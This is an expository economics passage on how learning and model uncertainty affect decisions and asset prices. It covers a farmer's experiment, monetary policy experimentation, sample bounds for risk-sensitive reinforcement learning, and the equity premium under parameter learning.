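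When actions produce information, a person may accept a worse result today to know more tomorrow. Free information can't hurt a risk-sensitive person, because a signal never lowers the value of an unchanged plan. The person still has to decide how much to give up for information that isn't free.

Suppose a farmer has two models of a new field, poor soil and good soil, and gives them equal odds. The value of the farm from next year on will be 0 if the soil is poor and 10 if it is good. A trial plot this year would reveal the soil in time to act on it. Without the trial, the truth comes out next year anyway, too late to change anything, so a taste for early news plays no part. With θ = 5 and β = 0.9, consider two versions of what the farmer could do with the result:

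| | Value if soil is poor | Value if soil is good | Mean | Certainty equivalent | Most the farmer would pay: expected utility | Most the farmer would pay: θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.83 | | |
| Trial lets the farmer plant a premium crop on good soil | 0 | 14 | 7 | 3.17 | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| Trial lets the farmer repair poor soil | 4 | 10 | 7 | 6.15 | 1.80 | 2.99 |

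If the trial lowers utility by 1 unit, the expected-utility farmer will run it to find out whether the soil suits a premium crop, but the cautious farmer won't. If it lowers utility by 2.5 units, the cautious farmer will run it to find out whether the soil needs repair, but the expected-utility farmer won't. Without a trial, the worst-case model assigns an 88 percent probability to poor soil. The cautious farmer therefore gives little weight to a benefit that arrives only on good soil, and values one that arrives only on poor soil at nearly twice its average.

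Many models of experimentation are of the first kind. In a two-armed bandit problem, a person repeatedly chooses between an option with a known return and one with an unknown return. The safe option is always available, so information can only reveal an opportunity. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2020) solves a version with Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, as a game between the person and an adversarial nature. The best strategy is to explore the uncertain option only while the probability that it is good is above a cutoff, and the paper gives a formula for that cutoff.

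Caution raises the cutoff for trying a new method. Suppose a single trial costs 1 and reveals whether the new method is worth 10 more than the old one, with β = 0.9. An expected-utility person tries it if the chance that it is better exceeds 11 percent. With more caution, the cutoff rises to 23 percent at θ = 5 and 67 percent at θ = 1. A cautious person can therefore miss a good method permanently, because they never collect the evidence that would change their mind.

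### A central bank with two models

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, study the same problem in monetary policy. They consider a central bank in the early 1960s that has two models of inflation and unemployment. The bank sets a target v for next quarter's inflation to keep the discounted sum of U² + λv² low, where U is unemployment and λ is the weight on inflation. Actual inflation is v plus a shock. In the first model, associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher inflation changes unemployment, so the bank can trade one for the other. In the second, associated with Robert Lucas, only surprise inflation affects unemployment. The bank can't choose a surprise, so its best target is v = 0.

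The bank's state is last quarter's unemployment and the probability it assigns to the first model. Its choice of v affects what it learns, because v changes the first model's unemployment forecast but not the second's. The bank can learn more from observed unemployment when its target makes the two forecasts very different.

To isolate the value of experimenting, Cogley and colleagues solve two Bellman equations. In the first, the bank takes into account that its choice of v affects its future beliefs. In the second, it updates its beliefs each quarter but ignores this effect when choosing v, as under anticipated utility. With models calibrated to US data through the early 1960s, the gains from deliberate experiments are small, because ordinary shocks already move inflation and unemployment enough for the bank to learn a good deal without experimenting.

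Learning can matter even when the gains from experimenting are small. Svensson and Williams (2008) let the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and economic activity, switch between hidden regimes. In their examples, learning can have sizeable effects on the central bank's losses, and it usually but not always reduces them. Free information can't hurt the farmer, but it can hurt a central bank because firms set prices partly on what they expect the bank to do.

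All of these banks trust their two models and the probabilities they assign to them. In *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito, Hansen et al., 2008), the bank fears that both models are wrong in their details and that its prior over the models is wrong too. The paper computes the best rule for guarding against each kind of error, and the two fears change the rule in different ways.

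The farmer's problem suggests why. Once the soil is known, the outcome is certain, so T1, which guards against wrong dynamics within a model, has no effect. All of the caution in the table comes from T2, which guards against wrong odds on the soils. A farmer with θ_1 = 5 and θ_2 = ∞ would make the same choices as under expected utility. If the trial plot also exposed the farmer to the weather, T1 would make the trial less attractive. For the bank, T2 shifts weight to whichever model has the higher expected losses. If that is the Lucas model, in which the bank can't influence unemployment, the bank has less reason to test for a trade-off. T1 instead makes the bank worry about shocks to unemployment, whichever model is true.

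### Learning the odds from samples alone

A Bayesian needs a prior, and the results can depend heavily on it. Computer scientists often ask instead how much data a decision maker without a prior needs to be nearly right in every problem of a given size.

In the simplest setting, there are finitely many states and actions, period utility lies between 0 and 1, and a simulator can draw next period's state for any state and action. Experiments are therefore harmless, and the learner needs to economize only on the number of draws. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study the obvious method, in which the learner draws equally often from every state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and solves the risk-sensitive Bellman equation.

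Let N be the number of pairs and d the error in value that the learner will tolerate. Write L = 1/(1 − β) for the effective horizon, which is 10 periods when β = 0.9. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Mortensen and Talebi prove that the following number of draws is enough to bring the error below d with high probability:

N θ²L²/d² × exp(2L/θ)

They also prove that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer than

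N θ²/d² × exp(L/θ)

These were the first such bounds for this objective, and they are far apart. With β = 0.9 and θ = 1, the exponential in the first is 485 million, and in the second 22,000. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same method more carefully and lower the first bound to

N θ²L²/d² × (exp(L/θ) + exp(−L/θ) − 2)

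so the two now grow at the same exponential rate. A factor of L² remains between them, or 100 at β = 0.9. If the learner wants a good rule and not only accurate values, the upper bound is larger again, by the number of states or L², whichever is smaller. As θ goes to infinity the new bound for values approaches NL⁴/d², which is L times the best possible figure for a risk-neutral learner. There is probably some slack left in it.

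Risk-sensitive preferences average exp(−V/θ), so a disaster can noticeably lower an action's certainty equivalent even when it is too rare to be likely to appear in the data. Suppose that θ = 1 and an action leads to a value of 10, except for a 1 in 22,000 chance of 0. The mean is 9.9995, but the certainty equivalent is 9.31, because the rare outcome contributes about as much to the average of exp(−V/θ) as all the others together. Someone with 5,000 draws has an 80 percent chance of never seeing the 0, in which case they would value the action at exactly 10.

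The bounds look worse for patient people. With θ = 5, the latest bound is not far above its own risk-neutral limit at β = 0.9, but 1.2 million times that limit at β = 0.99. But with log utility L/θ equals γ − 1, so a fixed θ means a higher γ when β is higher. If the best state has k times the consumption of the worst, utility ranges over log k instead of 1, and the exponential becomes k^(γ−1). The discount factor drops out. The table gives the same multiple of the risk-neutral limit in terms of γ and k:

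| γ | k = 1.1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 13 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3,000 | 400 million |

So the task becomes exponentially harder when high risk aversion is combined with large differences in consumption, but a long horizon alone doesn't have this effect at a given γ. With γ = 10, a household whose consumption could fall by three quarters is very unlikely to learn its risks from experience, while someone who faces swings of 10 percent is hardly worse off than a risk-neutral learner.

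The lower bound rules out any method that always succeeds with a number of draws that grows only as a power of L/θ. It concerns the hardest problems, so a learner facing an easier one may need far less data. It also does not apply to a learner with a prior. A prior that gives disasters almost no probability removes the need to look for them, but the learner has then assumed that disasters are very unlikely without learning it from data.

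Simulators are also rare outside computer science. When the learner has only a fixed set of past data, the exponential bound from Bahrami and colleagues is multiplied by a measure of how rarely the data contain the actions that the best rule would take. Their method lowers the reward for actions with few observations, so the learner avoids them. If the data never include one of the best rule's actions, the measure is infinite, and more data of the same kind won't help.

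## What asset prices and estimates show

Between the end of 1929 and 2011, US shares returned about 7 percent a year more than short-term government debt, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The debt paid a real interest rate of 0.7 percent. In 1985 Mehra and Prescott pointed out that consumption is too smooth for expected utility to explain such a gap unless people are implausibly averse to risk, a problem economists call the equity premium puzzle.

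If growth is independent over time and people know its mean, the expected excess return on shares is γ times the covariance between share returns and consumption growth. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues estimate that dividends move about 2.5 times as much as consumption. With the quarterly σ of 1.35 percent used earlier, the covariance is 0.18 percent a year. With γ = 10, the expected excess return is therefore 1.8 percent a year, and a 7 percent excess return requires γ of about 39. Under power utility, γ = 10 already implies an interest rate of nearly 17 percent.

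Epstein–Zin preferences mainly correct the interest rate, which falls to 2.8 percent with γ = 10 and ψ = 2. The excess return stays at 1.8 percent because a bad quarter still gives investors no reason to expect lower growth later. Any improvement in the excess return has to come from risk in future value, and learning is one source of that risk.

### Learning how long depressions last

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also price shares in their economy where a depression like that of 1929–33 occurs about once a century. Log consumption grows by 0.54 percent a quarter on average in normal times and falls by 1.15 percent a quarter in a depression. Investors can see which state the economy is in but don't know the probability of staying in either. They start with unbiased beliefs, as precise as if they had watched the economy for 100, 200 or 300 years.

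The table gives averages over 20,000 simulated histories, all with ψ = 2. Excess returns are in logs, which lowers their average by half the variance, so the historical figure is 5.0 percent. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return (not in logs) divided by its standard deviation. The last three rows are for a second economy, described below.

| | Excess return, % a year | Standard deviation, % | Sharpe ratio | Interest rate, % |
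|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Depressions, γ = 4, probabilities known | 0.9 | 17.3 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| Depressions, γ = 4, 100 years of data | 5.6 | 18.1 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Depressions, γ = 4, 300 years of data | 4.3 | 18.5 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| Independent growth for certain, γ = 10 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| Doubt between two growth models, γ = 10, 300 years of data | 4.3 | 17.9 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
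| Long-run risk for certain, γ = 10 | 5.0 | 17.9 | 0.37 | 1.8 |

Even after 300 years of data, the excess return is about five times what it would be if investors knew the probabilities. An investor who has seen three 16-quarter depressions in that time still puts a probability of about 11 percent on the average depression lasting ten years or more, if we ignore the limits on the prior. Under anticipated utility, the excess return is back to 0.9 percent.

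Once a depression starts, each quarter it continues raises investors' estimate of how long depressions last. With 200 years of prior data, the expected excess return rises from 4.6 to 22 percent a year when the depression begins, and the standard deviation of returns rises from 15 to 81 percent. For investors who know the probabilities, the increases are from 0.5 to 10 percent and from 15 to 38 percent. Actual volatility also exceeded 80 percent in the autumn of 1929. Learning adds little to the initial crash, since the price-dividend ratio falls by 55 percent in the first quarter with learning and by 50 percent when the probabilities are known.

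After an unusually long depression, investors expect future depressions to be longer, and wealth stays lower relative to consumption. The difference in wealth between an economy that has had a short depression and one that has had a long one is about as large as the fall in wealth that a depression causes when investors know the probabilities.

### Doubting which model of growth is right

In the second economy, investors don't know whether growth is independent over time or contains the small persistent component of the Bansal–Yaron model. Growth is in fact independent, but investors who start with even odds give the persistent model an average probability of 19 percent after a century of data and 4 percent after three centuries. When that probability is 4 percent, the excess return is 4.3 percent, close to the 5.0 percent when investors are certain that the persistent model is true.

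Such a small probability matters because lifetime value is much lower under the persistent model. Investors who think that model unlikely face a small chance of learning that their future is far worse than they believed, and the certainty equivalent gives heavy weight to lopsided losses of this kind. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues call this risk "model disaster risk". It becomes negligible only when the probability falls below 0.01 percent, which takes about 800 years if investors start from even odds.

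As in the fragile-beliefs model of Hansen and Sargent, the price of risk is high when recent growth has been poor and low when it has been good. If the feared model has a 5 percent probability, the annual price of risk is 1.4 when its trend is three standard deviations below average and 0.07 when it is three above. When Collin-Dufresne and colleagues ran actual US consumption growth from 1947 to 2010 through the model, the price of risk ranged from about 0.3 in the mid-1960s to 0.85 in the Great Recession. But it fell during the 2001 recession because the fast growth of the 1990s had raised the estimated trend.

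Hansen and Sargent's own calibration is harder to compare with share returns, because they calculate prices of shocks and don't try to match an excess return. One part of the price comes from distrust of the shocks and is constant at 7 × 0.00468 a quarter, or about 0.07 a year, far below the historical Sharpe ratio of 0.35. A second part declines smoothly as the consumer learns the hidden states, and a third changes sign with the news about which model is right. In a variant with one shock and visible states, the total varies much less. The calibration is good evidence that doubt can make prices of risk move with the business cycle, but it doesn't show that doubt explains the return on shares.

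### Following one investor through US history

*Learning about Consumption Dynamics* (Johannes, Lochstoer and Mou, 2013) calculates what an investor would have believed at each date since the Second World War, whereas simulations show what happens on average. The investor starts with nearly flat priors in 1888, learns from consumption data from 1889 on, and compares three models. Consumption growth is independent over time in the first, switches between expansion and recession in the second, and can also enter a depression in the third. The investor soon becomes nearly certain that growth is not independent. At the end of the sample, the investor gives the depression model a probability of 1 to 2 percent, but a 3 percent fall in consumption in a single quarter would raise it to almost 50 percent.

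Johannes and colleagues then regressed excess returns on shares on the same period's revisions to expected growth and found a positive, statistically significant relation. Revisions by someone who knows the parameters and infers only the current state add no significant explanatory power. The revisions come from macroeconomic data alone, so share prices can't have influenced them. This is strong evidence that people learn about parameters, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about preferences. The positive sign also fits an EIS above 1. The regression doesn't show whether investors fear future revisions, because prices would also respond to news if investors treated each estimate as final.

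Johannes and colleagues priced shares at each date using Epstein–Zin preferences and the investor's current beliefs. They used anticipated utility because the three-state model has twelve unknown parameters. The average excess return in the data is 4.7 percent a year. The model produces 3.7 percent when the investor learns from consumption alone, 5.2 percent when they also learn from GDP, and less than half the observed figure when the parameters are fixed.

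Investors did not expect about half of the simulated excess return. They came out of the Depression and the war expecting a riskier and slower-growing economy than the one they got, and share prices rose as they revised their beliefs. This makes the results of Collin-Dufresne and colleagues harder to interpret, because investors in their model expect an excess return close to the historical average. If half of that average was good luck, the model's expected return is too high. Johannes and colleagues also solved the two-state case with investors who anticipate revising their beliefs, and the expected return rose strongly.

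### Ambiguity instead of risk aversion

Learning has much less effect if investors know all the parameters and have to infer only the current regime. Ju and Miao (2009), in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, report that ordinary Bayesian learning about a hidden boom or recession has small effects on prices, as one would expect from the earlier calculation, in which doubts about the regime soon faded. Ju and Miao therefore add the smooth ambiguity aversion described earlier. The calibrated model matches the average interest rate and the mean and volatility of the excess return. It also produces share prices that are high relative to dividends in booms, and expected excess returns that are high in recessions.

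Calibration can show that a model matches a few averages, but not how likely the whole record would be under the model. *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?* (Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu, 2018) uses Bayesian methods to estimate six models, three with ambiguity aversion and three with Epstein–Zin preferences. In the ambiguity models, estimates of risk aversion, γ, center on values between 0.8 and 5, ambiguity aversion, η, is between 6.9 and 23.5, and the EIS is above 1. The two models that combine ambiguity aversion with changing volatility fit better than the long-run risk model. Ju and Miao's original model fits worse than the long-run risk model, although it matches the average excess return well.

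Explaining asset prices with high ambiguity aversion (η) instead of high risk aversion (γ) is progress, because the usual arguments that γ = 40 is absurd are about gambles with known odds. But estimates of η vary by more than a factor of three across models, so we can't yet infer from the data how averse to ambiguity people are.

### When households can save

Consumption is exogenous in all these economies. In a production economy, households can respond to bad news by investing less, which smooths consumption and removes some of the risk. In *Parameter learning in production economies*, Mykola Babiak and Roman Kozhan test whether learning still matters in that setting. In their model, productivity grows by 0.52 percent a quarter in expansions and shrinks by 1.86 percent a quarter in recessions. Households don't know these two rates or how long each state lasts, and they have γ = 10 and ψ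 = 2.

Learning barely changes output, consumption or investment, but it more than doubles the excess return on shares. Other changes could also raise the excess return, so Babiak and Kozhan looked for the level of γ and the level of company debt that match it when households know the parameters. The table uses quarterly data from 1947 to 2016 and 100 years of prior learning.

| | US data | Learning, γ = 10 | Known, γ = 10 | Known, γ = 16.5 | Known, debt 2.2 times equity |
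|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess return, % a quarter | 1.59 | 1.83 | 0.76 | 1.61 | 1.58 |
| Standard deviation of excess returns, % | 7.75 | 5.47 | 3.92 | 4.71 | 9.24 |
| Share of dividend-yield variation due to changing expected returns | 69% | 53% | 2% | 44% | 34% |
| Share of five-year excess returns that the dividend yield forecasts | 24% | 22% | 4% | 13% | 9% |

Three of the four models match the excess return, and the model with learning does best on the last two rows. The 69 percent figure depends on the method, because a second method gives 33 percent for the data and 36 percent for the model with learning.

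The result also depends on how dividends behave. In a simple production economy, firms invest so much in booms that dividends fall, so shares act as insurance. Babiak and Kozhan make it expensive to cut investment and let firms borrow, so that dividends rise in booms. If raising and cutting investment are equally costly, the excess return with learning is only 0.68 percent a quarter, compared with 0.43 percent under anticipated utility. Learning therefore makes shares much riskier only if they are already risky without it.

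### Is the required risk aversion believable?

Chen, Favilukis and Ludvigson (2013), in *An estimation of economic models with recursive preferences*, estimated Epstein–Zin preferences from quarterly US data for 1952–2005. They estimated γ at between 17 and 60, with higher values for aggregate consumption than for shareholders' consumption, and the EIS at above 1. Almost nobody is as risk-averse as these values of γ imply. Offered an even chance of receiving either 50 or 150 every period forever, a person with γ = 17 would accept a certain 52 a period instead, and a person with γ = 60 would accept 50.6. In their tests, the estimated preferences explain returns across groups of shares better than power utility does, but less well than the Fama–French three-factor model, which uses financial returns themselves as the risk factors.

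One reply is that learning makes a moderately cautious person look extremely cautious, like the learner whose γ of 10 looked like 46 under power utility. This is a good explanation for high estimates based on power utility, but a weaker one for those of Chen and colleagues, whose model of preferences already includes risk in future value.

The depression economy is a better answer because it matches the excess return with γ = 4, whereas the economy with uncertainty between two growth models needs γ = 10. The production economy also has γ = 10, but its households value leisure too, and their risk aversion is about 30 by the formula Babiak and Kozhan cite.

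### Priors and the downward drift

The modeller chooses the prior, and a convenient choice could produce almost any price of risk. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues limit this choice by making beliefs correct on average and varying only their precision. They consider 300 years of data generous, since an investor in 1929 would then have data going back to about the opening of the Amsterdam stock exchange. Investors can also learn from depressions in other countries, but uncertainty remains. A study by Emi Nakamura and co-authors, using more than a century of data from many countries, puts the average length of a disaster anywhere between 4.5 and 9 years.

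The choice of models affects the excess return much more than the precision of beliefs does. As the data grow from 100 to 300 years, the probability of the persistent growth model falls from 19 to 4 percent, but the excess return falls only from 4.7 to 4.3 percent. At a probability of zero, the excess return is 0.7 percent. Whether to give the feared model any weight is therefore a choice that the historical record can't settle.

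Another objection is that the price of risk falls too fast to fit share prices when only average growth is unknown. It falls much more slowly when data on the unknown quantity are rare. The table shows how much of the extra reward for risk due to learning disappears between the first and second centuries of data.

| Unknown | Extra reward lost |
|---|---|
| Average growth | 50% |
| Length and growth rate of expansions and recessions | 45% |
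| Length and frequency of depressions | 17% |
| Which growth model is right | 4% |

The first row is for the price of risk and the others are for excess returns. In the depression economy, the price-dividend ratio rises by only about 10 percent over a century. In the data it rises by about 90 percent, partly because companies bought back shares instead of paying dividends. So the drift is no reason to reject learning in general, though it is strong evidence against the simplest version.

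### Telling learning from long-run risk

A model with parameter learning and the Bansal–Yaron model produce almost the same average returns, and investors in both fear lasting changes in growth. But revising beliefs about growth doesn't make actual growth more predictable, so consumption growth should be predictable only in the Bansal–Yaron model.

With Bansal and Yaron's persistence and volatility, and independent shocks to consumption and its trend, the trend predicts about 13 percent of the variation in consumption growth over the next year and 19 percent over the next five. If investors know the trend, the ratio of share prices to dividends reveals it and should predict growth about as well. In US data from 1947 to 2016, Babiak and Kozhan find that the ratio predicts 6 percent over one year and nothing over five. This favors learning, although seventy years contain only fourteen separate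 five-year periods. It does not favor learning in their own model, where the ratio predicts 8 and 6 percent with learning, and 6 and 5 percent without it.

Learning can also explain why regressions like Hall's often put the EIS close to zero. When people are learning about growth, the interest rate moves with their estimate of growth while actual growth doesn't, so the coefficient is near zero even when the EIS is 1 or more. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues confirm this in simulated data. If they are right, these regressions are weak evidence about people's willingness to move consumption between dates.

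Johannes and colleagues point out two more effects of learning. Without learning, shocks to growth die out, so interest rates on extremely long loans should be constant. A learner's revisions to beliefs are permanent, so these rates move, as they do in practice. Learning also makes dividend yields forecast returns well within a sample but poorly outside it, as other researchers have found in the data.

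The consumption data themselves give less support to learning about a constant growth rate. Johannes and colleagues' investor rejects independent growth, though the persistence comes from business cycles, which could explain why growth is predictable over one year but not over five. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues' investors start the postwar period with a 9 percent probability on the long-run risk model, and that probability rises to 50 percent by the end of 2010. The data were therefore about ten times as likely under long-run risk as under independent growth, even though prices predicted growth so poorly.
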